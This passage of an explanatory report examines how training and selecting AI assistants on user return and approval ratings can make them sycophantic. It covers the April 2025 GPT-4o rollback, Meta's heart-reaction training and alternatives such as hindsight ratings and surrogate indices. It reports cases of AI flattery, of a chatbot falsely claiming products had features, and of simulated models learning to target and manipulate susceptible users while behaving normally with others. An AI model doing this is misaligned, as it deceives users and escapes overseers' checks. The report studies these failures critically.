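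These users had not necessarily received bad answers, unlike the people who talked to a flattering assistant about their quarrels. Zhao and colleagues did not measure what participants lost in speed or quality by doing without AI, so the experiment can't show whether they were better off overall. A man who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken gets a correct answer in seconds and has good reason to ask again. But he doesn't ring his mother, and asking him about the quality of the answer would not reveal that loss.

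## What happens when assistants are trained or selected on return and approval

Companies change their assistants in response to return and approval figures, both by training models on users' reactions and by using those reactions to decide which version to release. If the figures are a poor measure of how much users benefit, these changes can make the next version worse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains and tests ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the finished model behaves. Once a new version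 has passed its checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test with a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how they use the product.

Few users rate responses, so companies often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what users would have rated highly. Suppose people ask whether to lend their savings to a friend's start-up, and those told that it is a generous idea press thumbs-up twice as often as those warned how often start-ups fail. A reward model trained on these ratings will score encouragement highly. Training the assistant on those scores will make it more encouraging to everybody, including people who needed the warning, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

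### Picking the best of ten versions

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The usual, simpler version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose a company builds ten versions of its assistant and releases the one with the highest return rate. If return rates follow a bell curve, the highest of ten will on average be 1.54 SD above the mean. A version that is 1 SD above average on return will on average be above or below average on benefit by the correlation between the two, so for the winner

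expected change in benefit = correlation × 1.54 SD.

The SD here measures variation between versions, not between users. The table also includes the case where the company chooses from 100 versions, the highest of which is on average 2.51 SD above the mean.

| Correlation between return and benefit | Expected benefit, best of 10 | Expected benefit, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.54 SD | +2.51 SD |
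| 0.3 | +0.46 SD | +0.75 SD |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.31 SD | −0.50 SD |

A weak positive correlation still helps, but the company gains less than a third of what it would by choosing on benefit directly, and the winner has a little under a one-in-three chance of being worse than the average version. With a negative correlation, a more thorough search does more harm. The company can't tell from return rates which row applies, because the winner's return rate is equally high in all of them.

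Small losses can also add up. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, when it was ChatGPT's default. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten versions five times, with a correlation of −0.2 between score and benefit, would lower benefit by about 1.5 SD if the versions varied as much each time.

### Why a good correlation can turn bad

Comparing existing products may not show a company which row it is in. It would probably find that people return more to the better products, but existing products differ a great deal in competence, and greater competence increases both return and benefit. Ten versions built from one underlying model are about equally competent, and differ more in tone and in how readily they agree.

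Suppose that return equals competence plus flattery, and benefit equals competence minus half of flattery. Among existing products, competence and flattery are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The correlation between return and benefit is then 0.76. Among a company's own ten versions, competence and flattery are still uncorrelated and flattery varies just as much, but competence has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The correlation is then −0.32. Users respond to competence and flattery in the same way in both cases, but if the company relied on the first correlation and chose the version with the highest return, it would probably choose the wrong one.

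Training can go further than selection because it isn't limited to versions somebody thought of building. It favors any behavior that raises the score, including behavior too rare to affect the original correlation.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained the company's assistant on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. They warn that retention itself can be much harder to model, since it depends on so much besides any one reply.

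The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users would give hearts and tested it on ten earlier versions of the assistant. Its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts, but those ten versions had not been trained on hearts directly. They then trained three new versions that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and compared them in a live A/B test.

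| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Slightly lower | Lower |
| 0.3 | +28% | Lower still | Lower, by a similar amount |

Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28% rise means roughly 1.3 per 1,000 instead of 1. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When training weighted hearts too heavily, the model began repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because users often give a heart as they end a conversation.

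Han and colleagues had found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated, yet putting more weight on hearts lowered helpfulness. Part of the reason may be that effort put into raising one score is not available for another. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, since it came from a model trained on annotators' judgements. The conflict with safety is easier to explain, because users seldom give a heart to an assistant that refuses a request, even when it is right to refuse. The researchers preferred the version with the smaller weight on hearts, which kept most of the helpfulness.

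### Earlier warnings

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, had already used this approach to raise retention. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on users' behavior, such as whether they replied again or asked for a different response. As in the best-of-ten example, but on a smaller scale, the chatbot wrote several candidate replies to each message, four in one experiment, and showed the user only the highest-scoring one.

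Irvine and colleagues report that conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The underlying model stayed the same, so the company achieved these gains only by choosing among replies the model could already write. They argue that engagement is the right goal for a chatbot meant to entertain, and for many users it may be. But they measured conversation length, rejected replies, star ratings and retention, none of which can distinguish time that users enjoyed from time they regretted.

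*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined whether ordinary approval ratings favor flattery. It studied the preference model, a reward model built from human judgements, that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. This model sometimes scored a sycophantic answer above a more truthful one. Optimizing for its scores increased some kinds of sycophancy, such as praising an argument because the user liked it, but picking the highest-scoring of several answers reduced other kinds. A company that tests for only one kind could therefore miss a rise in another.

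*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) tested training on ratings from users themselves. In its simulations, models learned harmful and manipulative behavior. Even when as few as 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, models could learn to identify and target them while behaving normally with everyone else. The models' private reasoning contained some strategic manipulation, but more often it was distorted to justify the behavior that training had rewarded.

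The users were simulated, so the study can't show how often this would happen with real people. It does show how a company could miss the problem. If 1,000 of the 50,000 people in an A/B test were susceptible, reviewers who read 100 conversations at random would expect to see only two with susceptible users. Those 1,000 people would be delighted, so the average rating would go up slightly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

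OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers such ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially thought that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably added to the shift toward sycophancy.

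The usual checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the people in the A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release evaluation for it. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

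The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The rollback took about a day. At the time, around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

It isn't clear how much of this the thumbs-up signal caused. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system message (the standing instructions) that had "unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode is stronger evidence that approval failed as a check on the finished model than that it created the problem.

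OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also planned an optional trial phase for volunteers and fuller notes on each update's known faults. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But measuring satisfaction later helps little when the advice is a credence good, meaning that users can't reliably judge its quality even after following it.

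### What employees told reporters

Later reporting gives return rates a larger role than OpenAI's account does. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidates for the April update and narrowed them down to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the answers of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too quick to prolong conversations and praise the user, but OpenAI chose it on the basis of the test results.

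Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* in the *Wall Street Journal*, trace the problem back to how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. OpenAI trained the model heavily on these choices, a method staff called "local user preference optimization". People who worked on the model said that early versions trained this way barely improved on tests of science or reasoning, yet did far better than expected when visitors to a public comparison site chose between answers. One described the increase in daily users as a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

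If that is right, GPT-4o resembled the ten versions in the example above, which differed little in competence but a lot in appeal. OpenAI has confirmed only part of this.

| Claim | Source | What OpenAI has said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| The April update added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | OpenAI | Confirmed |
| People in the A/B tests liked the update | OpenAI and Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Confirmed, and given as the reason for the launch |
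| They were also more likely to return daily | Four employees, in Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Its account lists usage patterns among the things A/B tests measure, but gives no return figures |
| Return rates were an important measure by April 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | A spokesperson said it pays attention to whether users return, as a sign of usefulness |
| Training on users' choices greatly increased daily use | Unnamed staff, in Schechner and colleagues | A spokesperson said it balances user feedback with expert review and testing |

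The rollback did not remove the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from March, known as GG, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG remained the default without causing a similar outcry.

### Claims in court

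State governments allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to increase use. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues that agreeable replies prolong conversations, provide training data and lead people to buy subscriptions. Its main example is Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded over several weeks that he had made a great mathematical discovery. ChatGPT told him he would need a paid plan to develop the theory, and he bought one immediately. The complaint bases its claims about sycophancy on press reports and published research, not on OpenAI's own test results.

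Internal records may still become public. On 12 June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on how it keeps users engaged and on sycophancy, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). A subpoena doesn't establish that a company did anything wrong.

Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, claiming that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it (People's Daily Online, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built in protections for children and reminds people to take breaks. It also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). A low average is some evidence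 that most teenagers don't spend hours on ChatGPT, but it is little evidence about the heaviest users or about whether the company chose versions by how often people returned.

The employees' account of HH would not prove the states' case, because a company that only wanted to build what its users liked could have chosen the same version. This also means that good intentions offer little protection against Goodhart's law.

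### Whether users punish flattery

A company might reply that the problem corrects itself, because people dislike flattery once they notice it and stop paying for an assistant that doesn't help. OpenAI made a similar argument about subscriptions in August 2025.

The reaction to HH somewhat supports this. Users complained immediately, and one mocked the model by asking about a "soggy cereal cafe", an idea the model replied had potential. OpenAI reversed the update within days. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) also found that some people who noticed sycophancy stopped having conversations with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. A return rate would barely reflect this change, though, since someone who now uses ChatGPT only to format spreadsheets may still open it every day.

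But the same version had just won an A/B test. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who were reacting to flattery absurd enough to notice. The threat of users leaving may therefore keep flattery from becoming too obvious without reducing the milder kind, which participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often mistook for fairness.

Paying customers have also asked for the agreeable model back. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for subscribers. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o for good, users protested again. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it daily, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be perhaps 100,000 people. This suggests that few people were deeply attached to it, but the figure is hard to interpret because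 GPT-4o was no longer the default. Those who were attached may have valued its warmth rather than its flattery.

Subscriptions encourage a company to think beyond the next conversation. Suppose a plan costs $20 a month and 5% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400. If cancellations fall to 4%, the average subscriber stays for 25 months and pays $500. The company gains the extra $100 whether people stay because the assistant does better work or because they have grown attached to it.

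Competition can strengthen either motive. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that in December, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI says it has adjusted its training so that these signals don't become too powerful. But the pressure has continued. The company missed several monthly sales targets and was still struggling to keep subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

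The same Bloomberg report attributes the missed sales targets partly to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses. These customers can check much of an assistant's work, so a company competing for them has good reason to make its assistant more useful. A company competing for people who want advice about a quarrel has less to lose if its assistant tells them they are right, because that advice is harder to check.

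## Long-term outcomes that could replace return as a target

Companies train on return and approval partly because they can quickly collect a lot of data on both. A replacement has to track benefit more closely and still produce results early enough to influence the next version of the assistant. The main candidates differ in how long they take to measure, how much measuring them costs, and how easily a developer could raise them without helping anyone.

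| Measure | What it records | When | Main cost | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight rating | How good the user says the help was, after seeing the results | Days to months later | Reaching users again | Favor advice whose failures users never discover |
| Regret or endorsement | Whether the user stands by the choice | Days to months later | Reaching users again, and careful questions | Talk users into defending their choices |
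| Unaided performance | How well the user does without the assistant | Weeks to months later | Users' time and a suitable test | Teach the test |
| Lasting solution | Whether the problem went away and stayed away | Often about a month later | Follow-up, or access to records | Count silence as success |
| Wellbeing and time with others | Mood, loneliness, life satisfaction, hours spent with people | Weeks to months later | Large samples and private data | Survey people just after a soothing chat |
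| Randomized holdout | Any of the above, compared with people who did not get the change | Months to years later | Withholding a possibly better product | Pick the outcome or the end date afterwards |

A holdout is a way of comparing groups, so a company would have to combine it with one of the other measures.

### Ratings given once the results are in

When people rate an assistant straight after a conversation, they are partly rating what they expect to happen next. Training on those ratings therefore rewards an assistant for making the prospects sound better than they are. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive by showing raters the consequences first. Real consequences take time, and exposing people to bad ones would be hard to justify, so the method simulates them. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

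In the main experiment, the assistant was a shop's chatbot with access to the features and prices of three products. A second language model played the customer, who had to ask about the products and then bought one or none. In ordinary training, the customer compared two such conversations and picked the better one. In hindsight training, before choosing, the customer learned whether the purchase met a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television.

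Liang and colleagues also scored what customers ended up with. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Any other purchase scored

utility = lowest price of a suitable product / price paid.

A customer who paid $800 when the shop had a suitable television for $600 would score 0.75.

As training on immediate ratings continued, the ratings rose while utility fell below zero. In one example, none of the three products had 8K resolution, but the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did. The chatbot with hindsight training correctly said that none did. Hindsight training did not reward exaggeration, because the simulated outcome depended on the product and not on the chatbot's description of it.

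Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A satisfaction survey at the end of the chat would have found no difference between the two chatbots. People's first ratings were correlated with utility for the chatbot with hindsight training, but had no detectable correlation with it for the other chatbot. Immediate ratings may therefore be informative while an assistant is honest, but not once training on those ratings has led it to exaggerate.

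The shopping task suited this method unusually well because the success of a purchase depended on one fact, which the simulator had. To train an assistant this way to give advice about a quarrel, a company would have to simulate, for example, how a user's sister would react to a demand for an apology. If the simulated reaction was wrong, it could train the assistant to give bad advice, though it would not in itself reward flattery, because it would not depend on how the assistant had phrased its advice.

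The benefits also carried over unevenly to other tasks. On a separate set of tests, hindsight training raised the average score for avoiding made-up information from 0.44 to 0.50. The sycophancy score, where lower is better, fell only from 0.685 to 0.667.

### A lead that shrank in two weeks

Ratings can change with time even if nobody has misled the user. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked 517 employed adults to set three career goals for the coming month. One randomly chosen group talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a career coach chatbot that ran on Claude. A second group answered written questions on much the same topics, and a third only typed in their goals.

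Participants said how likely they were to recommend the system to a friend or colleague, on the day and again two weeks later. In the second survey, they also rated their progress on each goal. The analysis covered the 323 people who finished both surveys and passed the attention checks.

| Chatbot's lead | Over the written questions | Over no support |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation score, same day | 0.52 SD | 0.86 SD |
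| Recommendation score, two weeks later | No detectable lead | 0.32 SD |
| Progress on goals, two weeks later | 0.08 SD, which could be due to chance | 0.33 SD |

The same-day scores ranked the three methods in the same order as the later progress ratings, but greatly exaggerated the chatbot's advantage over a written questionnaire. The progress ratings would have been more useful to an employer deciding whether to pay for the chatbot or hand out the questionnaire.

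The average recommendation score across all three groups rose slightly over the two weeks, from 5.68 to 5.94. The chatbot's lead must therefore have shrunk at least partly because people in the other groups rated what they had used more highly than before.

After two weeks, the chatbot's lead over no support was almost the same for recommendation as for progress. This result is encouraging for delayed ratings, but participants judged their own progress in the same session, so a good mood could have raised both answers. The comparison with the questionnaire is also uncertain. People had to spend at least 20 minutes on it, and 53 gave up on the first day, so those who remained may have been unusually diligent.

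A developer could still raise delayed ratings without improving the assistant's help. It could survey only people who still use the assistant, which would leave out many who were disappointed, or send a friendly check-in message just before the survey, which would remind people how much they had enjoyed the conversation.

### Regret and reflection

When users are asked about regret, they judge the decision they made rather than the service. A company can sometimes observe regret without asking, as Liang and colleagues did by letting buyers return the product. A programmer who undoes a change the next morning gives similar evidence.

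Regret is also a biased measure, because bad advice to make a change is easier to recognize than bad advice to stay put. Someone who takes a new job on an assistant's advice and hates it will know that the advice was bad, but someone who turns the job down may never find out what it would have been like. An assistant trained to minimize regret could become too cautious as a result. People also defend their past choices, so the man who demanded an apology from his sister may still think a year later that he was right.

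An alternative is to ask people what they want before they have anything to defend. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system that does this through a guided conversation, in which the user comments on examples of an AI agent's behavior. A language model suggests which features the user seems to be judging by and others that might matter, and the user revises this standard until it seems right. A language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new behavior by that standard.

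A student could use such a system to explain that a good tutor lets her struggle for a while, and training could then reward that behavior even when she would have rated the session poorly. However, the language model proposes some of the features, so it can influence the standard it later applies.

### Satisfaction that grows with dependence

Long-term satisfaction can reflect dependence on the assistant, so waiting longer to ask people how satisfied they are does not solve every problem. Suppose a manager writes reports that her colleagues would score 60 out of 100, and an assistant raises them to 70. After two years of letting it draft everything, her reports still score 70 with its help but would score only 45 without it.

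If a survey asks how much the assistant helps her, she will compare her 70 points with it to her 45 without it. Its help now seems worth 25 points instead of 10, so her satisfaction and her return intention both rise. A similar manager who never had the assistant still writes reports worth 60. Her reports are worth 10 points more than his when the assistant is available and 15 points less when it isn't.

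A longer delay would increase this error, since her skills would have more time to fade. OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction heavily could therefore favor the versions people find hardest to do without.

An assistant can change a user's preferences as well as their skills. Li and colleagues point out that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. If an assistant has spent months agreeing with a man that his friends can't be trusted, he may sincerely prefer talking to the assistant.

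Satisfaction can also rise for good reasons, such as users learning to ask better questions. To tell good reasons from bad ones, a company could test what users can do without the assistant, or compare them with people who never had it.

### Skills, solved problems and wellbeing

Unaided tests can reveal losses that users don't notice, like those of the Turkish pupils who practised with a plain chatbot. But they take up users' time and make sense only for skills people want or need to keep. A language-learning app could offer a ten-minute conversation without hints once a month, and most learners would probably understand why.

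*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes estimating changes such as loss of skill from what users write, and using the estimates in training as part of the reward or as a constraint. This takes no time from users, but training could raise their estimated skill by getting them to sound more expert than they are.

A company can treat unaided performance as part of the reward or as a constraint. If it is part of the reward, a large rise in satisfaction can compensate for a loss of skill. If it is a constraint, the company maximizes satisfaction only among versions that keep unaided performance above some minimum. A constraint also gives less reason to teach to the test, because raising the score further above the minimum has no further benefit.

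For many requests, the natural outcome to measure is whether the problem stayed solved. Suppose 100 people take the earlier printer problem to each of the two assistants. The first suggests restarting the printer, which works at once for 90 people, but only 10 still have a working printer a month later. The second suggests setting a fixed address, which works for 75 people at once and for 70 a month later. Ratings at the end of the chat would probably favor the first assistant, while a follow-up after a month would favor the second.

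Return can be part of this measure if the company looks at why people return. Coming back with the same fault counts against the assistant, but coming back with a different problem, such as a tax form, does not. People who never reply to the follow-up are harder to classify. Some fixed their printer and others gave up and bought a new one, so a company that counts them all as successes will overstate its results.

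Wellbeing needs a longer questionnaire and a much larger sample. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest established instruments, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, alongside outcomes specific to the decision or habit that the user wanted help with. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual level of significance, a two-group experiment needs roughly

people per group = 16 / (effect size)².

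Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD, and detecting an effect of that size takes about 1,600 people per group. If only 5% of users answer surveys, a company has to invite 32,000 per group. That is feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users, though those who answer may not resemble the rest.

Averaging over all users can hide a larger effect on some of them. If one user in ten asks for personal advice, and a new version makes only those users lonelier, by 0.2 SD, the average effect is 0.02 SD and takes 40,000 people per group to detect. A study of advice-seekers alone would need 400 per group. The company should identify advice-seekers from what they did before the test, since the new version might itself change who asks for advice.

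A single score would also miss a lot. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) lists four areas in which AI may provide immediate value but cause long-term harm: cognitive capacity, relationships, mood, and a person's agency and identity. If an assistant improved someone's mood but weakened their skills, a company that tracked only mood would record only the improvement.

### Rewards that cover weeks

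A model produces thousands of words before anyone knows whether its advice worked, so the eventual outcome gives little information about which replies to encourage. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and describe three ways around it, from the least to the most resource-intensive.

The easiest alternative to return is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. Otherwise, training could reward an assistant for adding "but think how she might feel" to every reply, whether or not it helps the user.

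The second method is to train a model to predict the user's long-term outcome from an unfinished conversation, and to reward replies that improve the predicted outcome. The most expensive method is to compare whole conversations by what happened afterwards, preferring those that left users with less regret or greater clarity. This avoids judging single replies, but someone has to collect the outcomes over time.

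Feedback over several weeks already exists for AI agents doing tasks. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents on weeks of replayed real events. One method records each day what the agent committed to and how that turned out, then adds the record to what the agent reads next. In another, three agents start together, and each day the system accepts only the commitments of the agent with the best record so far. Both methods use settled outcomes instead of opinions, but they score the agent's commitments, not anyone's welfare.

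A reward can also be based on long-term behavior without measuring whether users benefit. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest approximates "long-term user value" using signals that include how much people engage later in a session, whether they come back and whether they take up new interests on the site, along with negative signals. This approximation may well predict retention better than clicks do, but it is still a prediction of how much people will use the site.

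### Keeping some people off a change

The most direct way to learn what a change does over a year is to withhold it from a random group of users for a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies handle such tests, based on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, because long ones are hard to maintain and can deny some users a better product. Still, at least seven platforms have tested single features for three months or more.

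The experts agreed that effects rarely change direction over time. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the two-week results would have led to the same launch decision as the two-month results. Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

The known exceptions often involve quality. Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed with weaker protection against clickbait and similar posts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually came back less often. In both cases, users seem to have needed time to notice the lower quality.

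Even an effect that keeps its direction may be mostly invisible at first. Sigerson and colleagues report that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size along a simple exponential curve, a one-week test would capture

1 − 0.5^(7/30) ≈ 15%

of the final effect.

This evidence concerns business outcomes, such as activity and retention. Netflix's 95% figure shows that early results reliably predict later results of the same kind. It doesn't show that early or later results reliably indicate whether users benefit. Facebook didn't need to know whether its more active users were better off.

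To measure benefit, an AI company could keep 1% of its users off a new memory feature for a year, then compare the two groups' unaided performance, loneliness and solved problems. Some of the 1% would switch to a rival with a similar feature, as many people in the AVA trial did, which would shrink the measured effect. The company would also keep updating the feature, so the test would measure a year of updates together rather than the original feature alone. The company could also choose whichever outcome or end date looked best, unless it had committed to both beforehand.

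### Predicting the outcome from early measures

A company that releases a new version every few weeks can't wait a year for each result. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to combine long-term evidence with short experiments. A surrogate is an early measurement that researchers use to predict a later outcome, and a surrogate index combines several surrogates into one prediction.

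The first step uses past data on people whose later outcomes are already known. From these, the company learns the average outcome Y for people with early measures S and starting characteristics X:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

In the second step, the company runs a short experiment, measures S for everyone in it and fills in each person's predicted outcome. The estimated long-term effect is then

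average index with the new version − average index with the old version.

If the prediction is a weighted sum of early measures, the estimated effect is the same weighted sum of the changes in those measures.

The method relies on three assumptions. First, the groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early measures must relate to later outcomes in the same way as they did in the past data. Third, the new version must affect the outcome only through the early measures, an assumption called surrogacy. Two people with the same early measures and starting characteristics should then do equally well later on average, whichever version they used.

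Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-assistance program for welfare recipients in California. Researchers had followed participants for nine years, so Athey and colleagues could compare their predictions with actual outcomes. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used data from three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted employment over the nine years.

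With a year and a half of early data, the index estimated the program's effect on employment at 6.1 percentage points, compared with a true effect of 6.4. Assuming that the effect seen in that period would last produced an estimate of 11.7 points, nearly twice the true figure, because the program's benefits faded. With only three months of data, however, the index estimated the effect at 1.1 points.

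A business test was also encouraging. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index with actual revenue over 18 months and found that, after the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect. A policy aimed only at revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing. But the early measures in both tests included early versions of the outcome itself, such as early employment for later employment, whereas return is not an early version of benefit.

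### An index with the wrong sign

The earlier model of competence and flattery shows how the method can fail. Suppose a company has past records of students who used many different tutoring assistants. Competence and flattery varied independently across the assistants, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, and

return = competence + flattery

exam result = competence − 0.5 × flattery.

Flattery here means telling students that their work is right when it isn't. The company uses return as its only surrogate and fits a line to the past data. The slope of that line is the covariance of return and exam results divided by the variance of return:

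(4 − 0.5) / (4 + 1) = 0.7.

Each extra point of return went with 0.7 more points on the exam, so return looks like a good surrogate.

The company then tests a version that is 1 point more flattering and 0.2 points less competent. Return rises by 0.8, so the index predicts that exam results will rise by 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, but they fall by 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

Now suppose the company had also given students a short quiz without the assistant after four weeks. Flattery hurts the quiz more than the exam, because teachers have time to correct some of the mistakes before June:

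quiz = competence − flattery.

With both early measures, the past data give a different prediction:

exam result = 0.25 × return + 0.75 × quiz.

The new version lowers the quiz score by 1.2, so the index now predicts a change of 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.75 × 1.2 = −0.7, which is correct.

| Change caused by the new version | Points |
|---|---|
| Return | +0.8 |
| Quiz without the assistant | −1.2 |
| Exam result predicted from return alone | +0.56 |
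| Exam result predicted from return and quiz | −0.7 |
| Actual exam result | −0.7 |

Staticians call the first failure the surrogate paradox. It occurs when a change raises the surrogate, and people with a higher surrogate do better on average, yet the change makes people worse off. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that even a strong correlation between a surrogate and the outcome does not make the surrogate a good one.

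*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with higher surrogate scores must tend to do better, the change must not lower the surrogate score, and the change must not harm people who have the same surrogate score. Flattery breaks the last condition, because among students who are equally keen to return, those who had the more flattering version do worse on the exam.

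Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. In data on informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. The researchers suggest adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, for the same reason that the tutoring company needed the quiz.

The paradox can also arise without flattery. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that greatly increases use among people who were never likely to cancel but slightly reduces it among people who were, so average use rises while more people cancel.

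Adding the quiz corrects the index only because this version changed just two things and the two measures together capture both. If a version also led students to skip class, the index could be wrong again. The index would also fail if the company began to optimize for quiz scores. A version that drilled students on the quiz questions might raise their scores by 1 point and teach them nothing else. The index would then rise by 0.75, but exam results would not change. Sigerson and colleagues heard of a similar problem with return. A company can raise seven-day return by sending a notification every seven days, but return would then no longer predict later use.

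A company can check for such failures only by running some experiments to the end and comparing people who used different versions but had the same early measures. If their later outcomes differ, the early measures have missed something. Athey and colleagues ran this check in Riverside and found that early measures covering nine months or less clearly failed it.

### Who chooses the outcome

Critics could object that all these measures are paternalistic. A user who wants an essay written tonight has not asked anyone to protect her writing skills, and a company that trains its assistant to protect them substitutes its judgment for hers. Such an assistant could also nag. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) warns that too much intervention can be intrusive and can itself make people dependent.

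The objection that long-term outcomes involve a value judgment has force, but it applies to return as well. Users did not choose return as the target, and it favors people who want more of the assistant over people who want to need it less. A company that drops long-term outcomes for this reason still has to choose something to optimize.

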